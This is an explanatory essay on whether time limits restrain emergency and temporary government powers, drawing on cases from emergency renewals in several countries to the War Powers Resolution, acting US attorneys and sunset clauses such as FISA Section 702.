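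El Salvador's official homicide rate also fell, from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024, and the policy is very popular. President Nayib Bukele's government treats the low rate as a reason to continue, but the rate is also the best available evidence that the emergency of March 2022 is over. Because the legislature votes monthly on extending the powers, the government might have had to choose between these two interpretations, but Bukele's party and its allies hold nearly every seat.

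### France

Under a French law of 1955, the government can declare a state of emergency for twelve days, after which only parliament can extend it. The government declared one on the night of November 13, 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Officials could then order house arrests and searches without a judge's permission.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. The first vote in the National Assembly was 551 to 6. By May 2016 interest had faded, and of the 577 deputies only 46 voted for the extension and 20 against. On July 14 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The Assembly then voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for six more months.

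France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017. Two days earlier, Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, had signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The law let officials close places of worship, confine a suspect to one municipality, and search homes with a judge's approval. Parliament set an end date of December 31, 2020, for the most contested provisions. It then extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent.

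Whether the French limit held depends on which test one applies. The state of emergency ended lawfully, and the requirement for a judge's approval was a real restriction. But a government that had received certain powers for an emergency still had a good part of them six years later. Parliament no longer had to vote on them, so it had less control over them than it had in 2016. (Counter-terrorism laws often follow this path from a temporary to a permanent power.)

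### Ukraine

Ukraine has also renewed its emergency many times, and few people outside Russia regard that as an abuse. Parliament approved martial law on February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion. The first terms lasted 30 days, and since May 2022 they have lasted 90. APA's *Ukraine’s Rada extends martial law for another 90 days* (2026) reports that in October 2026 parliament extended martial law until January 29, 2027. This was the twenty-first extension, counting from the first term.

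The Russian invasion that justified Ukraine's first vote for emergency powers was still under way at the twenty-first. A long series of renewals is therefore weak evidence of abuse unless the original crisis has ended. The United States has kept renewing its Iran emergency even though the hostages went home in 1981.

Even so, deputies who vote to extend martial law in Ukraine are also voting to keep their seats, because the country cannot hold national elections under martial law and the constitution keeps the existing parliament in office until it ends. This is no reason to think the votes are insincere during an invasion, but the conflict of interest would become more serious if the fighting stopped and the extensions continued.

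### Nine days and six hours

Canada's government declared a public order emergency on February 14, 2022, after truckers protesting against COVID-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks froze some protesters' accounts, and police cleared the capital within a week. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating it.

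The emergency would have expired after 30 days, but the deadline played little part in ending it. The blockades were gone, and Canadian law gave the government good reasons not to prolong it. The government had to ask both houses for approval within seven sitting days, and a refusal by either would have ended the emergency. It also had to hold a public inquiry afterward. The inquiry concluded that the government had been justified, but a federal judge ruled in January 2024 that it had lacked the legal grounds to declare an emergency.

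South Korea's case is odder, because its martial law had no deadline. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared it on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. His commanders banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some members climbed over fences to get in. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to demand that he lift martial law. He did so at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring it.

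Yoon's martial law, like an American national emergency, continued until someone voted to end it. But the South Korean constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demands it, and gives him no veto. Congress wrote a similar rule into the National Emergencies Act but could not keep it after *Chadha*. Under the current American rule, Yoon could have vetoed the Assembly's decision, and just over a third of the members could have sustained the veto.

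The Assembly's survival depended on more than the rule. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study credits a large public mobilization, the efforts of parliamentary staff, and some hesitation among the security forces. If the soldiers had sealed the building more quickly, 151 members might not have reached the chamber, and martial law would have continued by default. A power that lapsed after a day or two unless the Assembly approved it would have been safer, because martial law would then have ended if the president had blocked the vote.

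### Do emergencies damage democracies?

Emergencies that last for years may do harm that a count of renewals doesn't show. In *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2020) compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For a hypothetical democracy with a 4 percent chance of eroding in a normal year, the chance would be 7 percent in a year under emergency.

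A coup attempt or an insurgency gives a government a reason to declare an emergency, and it may also weaken democracy by itself, so a link between declarations and democratic decline doesn't prove that one causes the other. Peltz notes in *The abuse of emergency provisions* that crises usually come before the declarations. Causation may also run the other way, since a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency.

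Their earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase lower, at 59 percent, for the same number of countries over the same years. It compared an emergency to a fever, a possible symptom of a sick democracy that may also make the illness worse. The change from 59 to 75 percent suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the statistical model. The association is probably real, but it does not show how much risk a country would avoid by not declaring an emergency in the middle of a crisis, or whether a shorter deadline would help.

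Case studies show more clearly how the damage happens. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had each been democratic for at least 15 consecutive years before their democracies began to decline. In Turkey, the government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it in place until 2018. During those two years, the government purged judges, civil servants and academics, closed media outlets, and held a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. When the emergency ended, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could issue decrees under the new constitution.

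Hungary has had one emergency after another since 2015, sometimes two at once, over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. The government often used the resulting powers for unrelated purposes. A deadline on one emergency does little to limit a government's powers if it can declare another.

Dagan and Benvenisty see a clear link between emergencies and faster democratic decline. But they chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. They acknowledge that many democracies come through emergencies intact, and that leaders can dismantle a democracy without declaring an emergency. Their cases are most useful as evidence that a government can use temporary powers to make lasting changes, as in Turkey, where the old constitution did not return when the emergency ended.

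### Rising majorities

In his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger majorities over time to renew emergency powers. The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

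Suppose that 65 percent of the legislature supports an emergency power and nobody changes sides. The power passes the first vote and the second, which needs 60 percent, but fails the third, which needs 70 percent. It therefore ends four or five months after the legislature first approved it. Under a simple-majority rule, the same 65 percent could have renewed it forever.

Ackerman argues that a government can usually count on its own party, and on frightened opponents for a while after an attack, but that as the shock fades it should have to persuade people who have no wish to help it. At the last stage of his scheme, just over 20 percent of the legislature can end the power, whereas under the National Emergencies Act just over a third of one house can preserve it. South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of Ackerman's rule. A majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency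 once, for up to three months, and later extensions need 60 percent.

The rule would have had mixed results in the cases above. In El Salvador, 67 of the 84 legislators voted for the original emergency, just under 80 percent, so the same vote would have failed at the rule's last stage. But Bukele's side won 57 of 60 seats in 2024, after a reform that shrank the legislature, and would now clear any threshold Ackerman suggests. The Nazi Reichstag would have done so too. Rising majority requirements restrain a government only while a sizable opposition remains in the legislature.

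In Ukraine the rule might have ended martial law during the war. About 320 deputies voted for the extension of July 2025, and almost nobody voted against it. Because many seats were empty, that was roughly 80 percent of the deputies in office but only 71 percent of the 450 constitutional seats. The vote would have either barely met Ackerman's last threshold or clearly missed it, depending on whether empty seats counted, which has nothing to do with whether Ukraine was still in danger. A small party could also threaten to withhold its votes in a real crisis until it got something it wanted.

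One could reply that more of Ukraine's deputies would have turned up if the vote had been close. A legislature facing an invasion can probably muster an 80 percent vote. The harder cases are long, lower-level threats such as terrorism, where reasonable people disagree about whether the danger is still exceptional. Ackerman wants the power to end in those cases, while his critics think a fifth of the legislature should not be able to decide that.

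A government that expects to lose a vote can also avoid it. France put its emergency powers into an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority and eventually needed no renewal. Requiring 80 percent for temporary powers would make permanent ones more attractive. A government could also let one emergency end and declare a new one, for which the required majority would start again at 50 percent. Ackerman's scheme would therefore need limits on what ordinary laws can do and on how soon a government can declare a second emergency over the same threat.

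Some evidence links stricter rules to more violations. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and classes 115, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. More surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. Governments may have ignored the lawful route when they found it too difficult, or the extra requirement may have given them one more rule to break.

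## What happens when the holder decides whether the deadline has passed?

A time limit is weaker when it counts from an event, such as the outbreak of fighting or the departure of an official, and the holder gets to say whether that event has happened. By contrast, when Ukraine's parliament votes on martial law, nobody disputes the day on which it will expire. Romans argued over when Caesar's command in Gaul ended, and American presidents have had similar arguments over the time limits on wars that Congress has not authorized and on the service of temporary officials. Courts have repeatedly ruled against the government over temporary officials, but no court has ever ordered a president to end a war because the time limit had passed.

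### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, after years of war in Vietnam and a secret bombing campaign in Cambodia. It requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. He must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report, unless Congress authorizes the operation or extends the deadline. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

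If Congress does nothing, the operation has to end, unlike a national emergency.

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities" or name anyone to decide when they have begun or ended. It also requires reports on some deployments that involve no fighting, and those reports do not start its 60-day clock. Presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the resolution, without saying which kind of report they are sending. Only Gerald Ford has cited the clause that starts the clock, and he did so in 1975, after the operation to recover a captured merchant ship had ended. A vague report does not legally stop the clock from starting, because the 60 days also run from the date on which a report was due, but it leaves the president free to argue later that the clock never started.

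### Kosovo and Libya

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. Bill Clinton reported to Congress two days later, so his 60 days under the War Powers Resolution ended on May 25. The bombing continued until June 10. In late April the House of Representatives had refused to declare war, refused to order a withdrawal, and split 213 to 213 on a measure supporting the air campaign. In May Congress passed a law that helped pay for the campaign.

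The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by paying for it. The War Powers Resolution says that a funding law does not count as authorization unless it says so explicitly. The office replied that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate the wording of later laws, so the test was what Congress had intended in 1999. That is a serious legal argument, but a clear intention is hard to find, because the House had tied on the same question three weeks before the funding vote.

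Barack Obama's argument over Libya went further. American forces began bombing there on March 19, 2011, and the deadline passed on May 20. By then NATO was in command and the United States mostly supplied refueling and surveillance, although American aircraft and drones still fired on Libyan targets. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in June that these operations did not amount to "hostilities." He argued that the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using only modest force.

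Koh had a point about what Congress feared in 1973, as it reacted to a war that had killed about 58,000 Americans. But on his reading, a president could bomb a country indefinitely as long as it could not return fire. The Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer reportedly disagreed with him, but Obama adopted Koh's view. The operation ended on October 31, more than five months after the deadline.

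### Iran

The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Donald Trump reported to Congress on March 2. His report used the familiar "consistent with" wording, according to the legal website Lawfare. On April 7 he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The 60 days were due to end on May 1.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on April 30 that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire," according to Sen. Kelly's office's *Letter to OLC* (2026). The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the "hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated." PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that he described the threat from Iran as still "significant" in the same letter. He did not announce a withdrawal, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that American forces were still deployed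 in the region and blockading Iran.

Trump told Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7. Senator Mark Kelly's letter argues that both sides had kept using lethal force despite the ceasefire, and that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities. The resolution, as Sen. Schiff's office quotes it in *Sen. Schiff on Trump Administration's New Letter Claiming Iran War is 'Terminated'* (2026), requires a president to end "any use of United States Armed Forces." That includes a naval blockade, even if Trump was right that the shooting had stopped.

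Hegseth had also left open whether a ceasefire pauses the 60-day clock or ends it, which mattered when fighting resumed on July 7. Trump had used 36 of his 60 days by the time of the ceasefire. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, he had 24 days left, until July 31. If it ended the war, the new fighting was a new war with its own 60 days, lasting into September. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) describes his July notice as opening a new 60-day window. It also reports that Congress had passed resolutions to end American involvement.

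A new war needs a new clock, since otherwise a brief clash one year would use up the time for a different conflict the next. But the resolution does not specify how long the fighting must stop before a new clock can start. If a three-month pause under a blockade is enough, a president could fight for 59 days, declare a ceasefire, and later fight for 60 more.

### The case against a deadline in war

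Nixon made the best argument against the 60-day limit in his veto message. He argued that an enemy who knew the deadline would have a reason to hold out until it passed, and that a president running out of time might escalate to finish sooner. He also objected that Congress could take away a president's power without voting.

Kosovo supports the first part of his argument. Yugoslavia gave in about two weeks after Clinton's deadline, so if Clinton had obeyed it, the campaign might well have failed just short of success. The 30-day extension would not have helped, because a president can use it only to withdraw. However, Congress can prevent this problem by authorizing an operation early, before the enemy has a deadline to wait for. Clinton could not get that authorization from the House, which suggests that his difficulty was a lack of support more than the rigid deadline.

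Presidents have also argued that the resolution unconstitutionally restricts their power as commander in chief. On May 1 Trump told reporters he doubted that Congress could constitutionally use the resolution to force a debate on authorizing the war, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*. But the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could set a 60-day limit. Clinton, Obama and Trump all claimed to have complied with it, so they did not have to defend an open breach.

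### Why judges stay out

House members led by Tom Campbell sued Clinton over Kosovo. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the right to sue, which generally requires that the plaintiff has been personally harmed. The judges reasoned that Congress had other ways to stop a war, such as refusing to fund it. Ten House members sued Obama over Libya and lost in 2011, also for lack of standing.

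Members of Congress have asked courts to enforce the deadline, and so has a soldier. Nathan Smith, an Army captain serving in Kuwait, sued in 2016 over the campaign against the Islamic State, which he argued had long since passed the 60-day deadline. The judge found that he had no injury, because he was willing to fight and objected only to the war's legality. She also held that the question was for Congress and the president to decide. In 1982, another judge had ruled that a court was poorly equipped to determine whether American military advisers in El Salvador were involved in hostilities at all.

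If neither legislators nor soldiers can sue, it is unclear who can. Congress as an institution might have standing, but a majority willing to sue would probably first try to stop the war by passing a law, which the president could veto. The resolution originally let Congress order a withdrawal without the president's signature. Most lawyers think that provision became unenforceable after *Chadha*, the 1983 decision that also weakened the National Emergencies Act.

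### Temporary officials

The president nominates the 93 U.S. attorneys, who run federal prosecutions in their districts, and the Senate confirms them. When a post is vacant, the attorney general can appoint an interim U.S. attorney for 120 days. After that, the district's judges can appoint someone to serve until the Senate confirms a successor. Congress removed the 120-day limit in 2006 and restored it a year later, after George W. Bush's administration had dismissed several U.S. attorneys and critics accused it of planning to replace them without Senate confirmation.

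The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 sets a longer limit for acting officials across the executive branch. Normally the "first assistant," or top deputy, takes over the vacant job. An acting official can serve for 210 days, or about 300 if the vacancy exists when a new president takes office. The official can also stay while the Senate considers a nomination. If the nomination fails, another 210 days begin, and the same happens after a second failure. A president with two failed nominees can therefore have an acting official for three 210-day periods, or 630 days, plus the time the Senate spends on the nominations.

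Congress gave the Vacancies Act an unusually strong penalty. If someone performs an office's duties unlawfully, those acts have "no force or effect," and nobody can approve them afterward. But the penalty covers only duties that the law reserves for that officer, and an agency head can delegate most duties to someone else.

Governments have used delegation to avoid time limits altogether. William Perry Pendley ran the Bureau of Land Management, which manages about a tenth of the land in the United States, without Senate confirmation. The government maintained that he was not its acting director, only a deputy who exercised the director's authority. This resembles Obama's claim that bombing Libya did not count as hostilities. But in Pendley's case, Montana's governor was able to sue, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that Pendley had served unlawfully for 424 days. The judge later set aside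 several land-use plans that Pendley had helped to approve.

### Habba and Halligan

In March 2025 the Trump administration made Alina Habba, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, interim U.S. attorney for New Jersey. As her 120-day term was ending in July, the district's judges chose her deputy, Desiree Grace, to succeed her. Attorney General Pam Bondi dismissed Grace. Trump withdrew Habba's nomination for the permanent job, Habba resigned as interim, and Bondi appointed Habba first assistant U.S. attorney. Habba then claimed the vacant post as acting U.S. attorney under the Vacancies Act, which has a longer time limit.

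Judge Matthew Brann ruled in August 2025 that Habba had been serving unlawfully since July 1. He counted the 120 days from when her predecessor, John Giordano, became interim U.S. attorney, so replacing Giordano had not restarted the clock. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld her disqualification in December. It held that she was not eligible to be acting U.S. attorney and that Bondi could not get around this by delegating all of the office's powers to her, according to the newsletter Executive Functions. Habba resigned, and Bondi divided the job among three officials. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Rebuffed by Judges in Bid to Return Habba as Prosecutor* (2026).

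In eastern Virginia, the Trump administration used the 120-day appointment twice. Its first appointee, Erik Siebert, reached the limit in May 2025, and the judges kept him on. He left in September under pressure from Trump, who wanted charges against the former FBI director James Comey. Bondi then appointed Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor, for a new 120 days. Within three weeks, Halligan obtained indictments of Comey for allegedly lying to Congress and of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, for alleged mortgage fraud.

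Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases on November 24, 2025. She held that the attorney general gets 120 days for each vacancy, and that afterward only the district's judges can fill it. Otherwise an attorney general could avoid Senate confirmation indefinitely by making one short appointment after another. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Currie also set aside "all actions flowing from Ms. Halligan's defective appointment." The government obeyed the limit as it understood it, keeping Halligan in the job until January 20, 2026, exactly 120 days after Bondi appointed her.

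The dismissals allowed prosecutors to try again, but two more grand juries refused to indict James, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments*. Comey's case may be impossible to revive. Halligan indicted him five days before the time limit for the charge expired, and Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan's Invalid Appointment* reports that Currie strongly suggested it was now too late to indict him again.

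The government's appeal went before the Fourth Circuit in September 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the faulty appointment had doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court had not ruled by early December.

### Nevada, New York and the Supreme Court

The dispute over Habba's method has continued in other states. Sigal Chattah, the interim U.S. attorney for Nevada, resigned just before her 120 days ended in July 2025 and became first assistant. This prevented Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement (Sutherland, 2026, *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*). A judge disqualified her from several cases that September, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2026. Four days later, the Second Circuit held in *Office of the New York State Attorney General v. United States* (2026)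 that John Sarcone, who had sent subpoenas to Letitia James's office, had not validly served as acting U.S. attorney in northern New York.

The government has asked the Supreme Court to hear both cases, and the justices scheduled them for their private conference on December 4, 2026. In *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, the government asks whether someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy arises can serve as the acting official. It also asks whether an attorney general can instead delegate to that person every duty the law does not reserve for the vacant office.

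The government's position is stronger than its string of defeats suggests. The interim statute ends an appointment after 120 days but does not expressly forbid another, and Bondi relies on this to defend successive appointments. She also argues that any error over Halligan was at most a "paperwork mistake," and that she corrected it by approving the indictments herself (Burnson 2026, *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). But the Justice Department read the statute differently in 1986, when Samuel Alito, then one of its lawyers and now a Supreme Court justice, advised that the attorney general probably could not make a second interim appointment.

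There is also a practical case for flexibility. One senator from a nominee's home state can often block the nomination, as Nevada's Jacky Rosen threatened to do to Chattah, so the Senate may be why a job stays vacant. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) quotes the government's claim that administrations have used the first-assistant method "without meaningful objection for 25 years." The government adds that the Ninth Circuit's ruling affects offices that handle more than 8,000 cases a year.

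The warning about disruption is not very convincing, because the judges in Nevada and New Jersey removed the officials without throwing out the indictments. The lawful procedure can also work smoothly. Seidel reports in *Federal Appeals Panel Considers Who Can Fire Top Federal Prosecutors* that when Andrew Boutros's interim appointment in Chicago expired after four months, the judges chose him to continue. But the judges' power to appoint has little effect if the government can immediately dismiss their choice, as it did with Grace. The Ninth Circuit has heard a case on that question. Mark Freeman, a government lawyer, argued that prosecutors have so much power over citizens that the president must be "the one who can be blamed for it."

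### What a court can undo

A court can cancel an indictment or a subpoena but not an air strike, and a criminal defendant has an obvious injury, a lawyer, and a judge already hearing the case. These facts probably explain most of the difference between the two clocks. The government's legal arguments in the prosecutor cases were no weaker than Koh's argument about Libya, but someone could make a court examine them.

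Judges sometimes rule on disputes that involve war. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared naval war with France, although he had followed the president's instructions. Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports, and this one was sailing from a French port. Its owners had lost property, and a court could order the captain to pay for it. A company whose ship the Navy seized in the blockade of Iran might have a similar claim, although modern judges are more reluctant to second-guess a president during a conflict.

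Voiding an official's acts is also a limited deterrent. Currie dismissed the indictments of Comey and James because Halligan alone had presented them to the grand jury. The indictments in Nevada and New Jersey survived largely because career prosecutors with valid authority of their own had worked on them. So an official who overstays may lose very little if subordinates sign the papers. Appeals also delay enforcement. Chattah's 120 days ended in July 2025, but she was still running the office in November 2026 because the courts had put the ruling against her on hold.

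Judges have good reasons to be cautious about canceling an official's acts, since doing so can hurt people who relied on them. The same problem arises when someone acts under an expired power of attorney. Courts have long upheld many acts of people who only appeared to hold an office, so that old judgments and land titles remain valid when someone discovers a faulty appointment. But in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant who objects to a faulty appointment in time is entitled to a remedy. That gives defendants a reason to check a prosecutor's appointment early.

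A limit on war would need some other form of enforcement. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed shortening the 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically cutting off an operation's funding at the deadline. Their bill defined hostilities to include force that the United States uses remotely or intermittently, which would have ruled out Koh's argument about Libya and made Trump's argument about Iran much harder to defend. Officials who spend money that Congress has not provided can face criminal penalties, so the cutoff would have given them a personal reason to stop. Congress never passed the bill, and a president would very likely have vetoed it.

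## Do sunset clauses make laws lapse?

Sunset clauses usually don't make laws lapse. A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and legislatures have renewed most of the best-known laws that carry one. Unlike the 60-day limit on wars, a sunset clause sets a calendar date, so a president can't argue that the time limit never began to run.

A sunset clause can matter even if the law never lapses. Legislators may rewrite the law before they renew it. The end date may also have had its main effect years earlier, by persuading doubtful members to vote for the law.

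### From Jefferson to Colorado

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every law should expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing it longer would be "an act of force and not of right." Like Elbridge Gerry in the import-tax debate, he thought repeal would be too easy to block.

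Madison replied that property and contracts depend on laws, and that people would stop trusting both as the expiry date approached. But he supported end dates for particular laws. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, he had predicted that legislators would limit the duration of laws they had doubts about. Gersen notes that Madison proposed the end date for the import tax of 1789. Thomas Tudor Tucker, a congressman from South Carolina, wanted an end date in almost every statute.

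The British Parliament had been using much shorter limits for a century. From 1689 it passed a Mutiny Act almost every year, and without one the army had no legal power to court-martial deserters in peacetime. A king who wanted to keep an army had to keep calling Parliament. Parliament now passes a full act every five years, with a simpler vote in the years between. Britain's income tax also expires each year unless Parliament renews it. Robert Peel brought it back in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has kept renewing it since. The House of Commons did refuse once, in 1816, when it voted 238 to 201 against the government's plan to keep the wartime income tax after Napoleon's defeat.

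Colorado passed a sunset law for state agencies in 1976. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause, which puts an end date in one law, from a general sunset law like Colorado's, which requires the legislature to review and reauthorize agencies on a regular schedule.

### Using an end date to win votes

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act gave the government broad new surveillance powers, but 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Several members, including Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, had insisted on the end date. In 1994, the sponsors of the assault weapons ban, which covered certain semi-automatic rifles, accepted a ten-year limit to help win support. The ban passed the House by 216 to 214.

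These cases don't prove that the end date got the bills passed, since sponsors tend to offer one when a bill is already in trouble. An economic analysis that tried to correct for this estimated that a sunset clause raised the chance of passage by about 20 percent among the bills in Congress that had one.

An end date can also protect the people who write the law. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and the Federalists, who controlled Congress, used it against their opponents. It expired on March 3, 1801, the day before Jefferson took office as president, so he could not use it against the Federalists.

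Gersen thinks legislators should normally use temporary laws when they face a newly recognized risk, such as terrorism in 2001, because they know little at that point and may be overreacting. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for a presumption against temporary laws. She doubts that legislators can tell in advance which laws should expire and when, and thinks pressure from interest groups often keeps them from using new information at renewal. But she weakens this presumption for emergencies and experiments, which are close to the cases where Gersen's is strongest, so the two disagree less there than about taxes.

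Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, and Congress counts costs over ten years. If the cut is permanent, its official cost is $1 trillion. If it expires after five years, its official cost is $500 billion, which makes it easier to pass. If Congress then renews it for five more years, the total cost reaches $1 trillion, but members voted for only $500 billion at a time.

Supporters of temporary laws see an advantage here, because Congress has to count the second $500 billion before it renews the cut, whereas official estimates never include the cost of a permanent cut after the tenth year. Kysar replies that this works only if Congress follows its own budget rules, which nobody outside Congress can enforce.

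The 2017 tax cuts support her argument. Congress made the corporate tax rate cut permanent but set most of the cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025, because the procedure that let the Senate pass the bill with a simple majority did not allow the bill to increase the deficit after ten years. In July 2025 Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent. Extending them would cost roughly $3.8 trillion over a decade, but Senate Republicans measured the cost against a forecast that assumed the cuts would continue, so by their measure the extension cost almost nothing.

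Kysar also argues that expiry dates encourage lobbying. A company that benefits from a temporary tax break has to keep defending it, and legislators can ask the company for support each time the break comes up for renewal. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. A congressional committee listed 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010.

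### Renewals that changed the law

Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire in late 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. It added some safeguards, but it would no longer have to review most of the provisions to keep them in force.

One of the two provisions that stayed temporary, Section 215, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress kept extending it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of almost everyone's phone calls in the United States. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, it lapsed for about two days while the Senate argued. Congress then restored it but banned the bulk collection of phone records. The end date gave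 reformers a chance to change the law, but they could use it only because Snowden had revealed the program. Most members of Congress had known much less about it when they renewed the provision in 2011.

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act, whose powers home secretary Roy Jenkins described as draconian, let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge and was supposed to last six months. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, then put permanent powers in the Terrorism Act 2000. Northern Ireland was in conflict for most of that time, so the repeated renewals, like those of martial law in Ukraine, aren't good evidence of abuse.

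Parliament did let a later power lapse. In 2006 it extended the time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 14 days to 28, but required regular votes to keep the longer limit. In January 2011 a new government chose not to ask for another vote, and the limit went back to 14 days. Police had not held anyone longer than that since 2007, so the power was easy to give up, but it would probably have remained law without the end date.

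### Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from U.S. companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant.

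The 2024 renewal changed the program, after reports that officials had made hundreds of thousands of improper searches. Supporters count 56 changes, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the site that "I don't think we know" what good they have done. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Congress also renewed the law for only two years, which put the next deadline in April 2026.

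At that deadline, House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, and lost both votes. Congress instead extended the law to April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Hours before that deadline, it extended the law again, to June 12, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favor (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House had also passed a three-year renewal, but it stalled in the Senate.

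In early June, Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats who had supported the Section 702 program said they would not renew it while Pulte was in line for the job. On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day.

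Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because any order in effect when the law ended stays in effect until the order expires (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). A special intelligence court had approved the program for another year in March, so agencies can keep collecting messages until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether Section 702 orders can outlast the law, but in 2008 the intelligence court upheld a similar rule after an earlier surveillance law expired.

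Like the provision for unfinished bankruptcy cases in 1800, the rule keeps work in progress from being cut off. But the government can choose when to ask for the court's yearly approval, and if it gets that approval just before the law expires, it can continue surveillance for almost another year. In 2024 the Biden administration asked for a new approval shortly before the deadline, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that surveillance could then continue even if Congress refused to renew the law.

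The delay also changed the bargaining. Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. A month later, Roll Call reported that nobody in Congress seemed in a hurry. "It's not really dark," said Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden. The lack of urgency reduced the pressure on the program's supporters to accept a warrant requirement, but also made it harder for them to frighten Congress into renewing the law unchanged.

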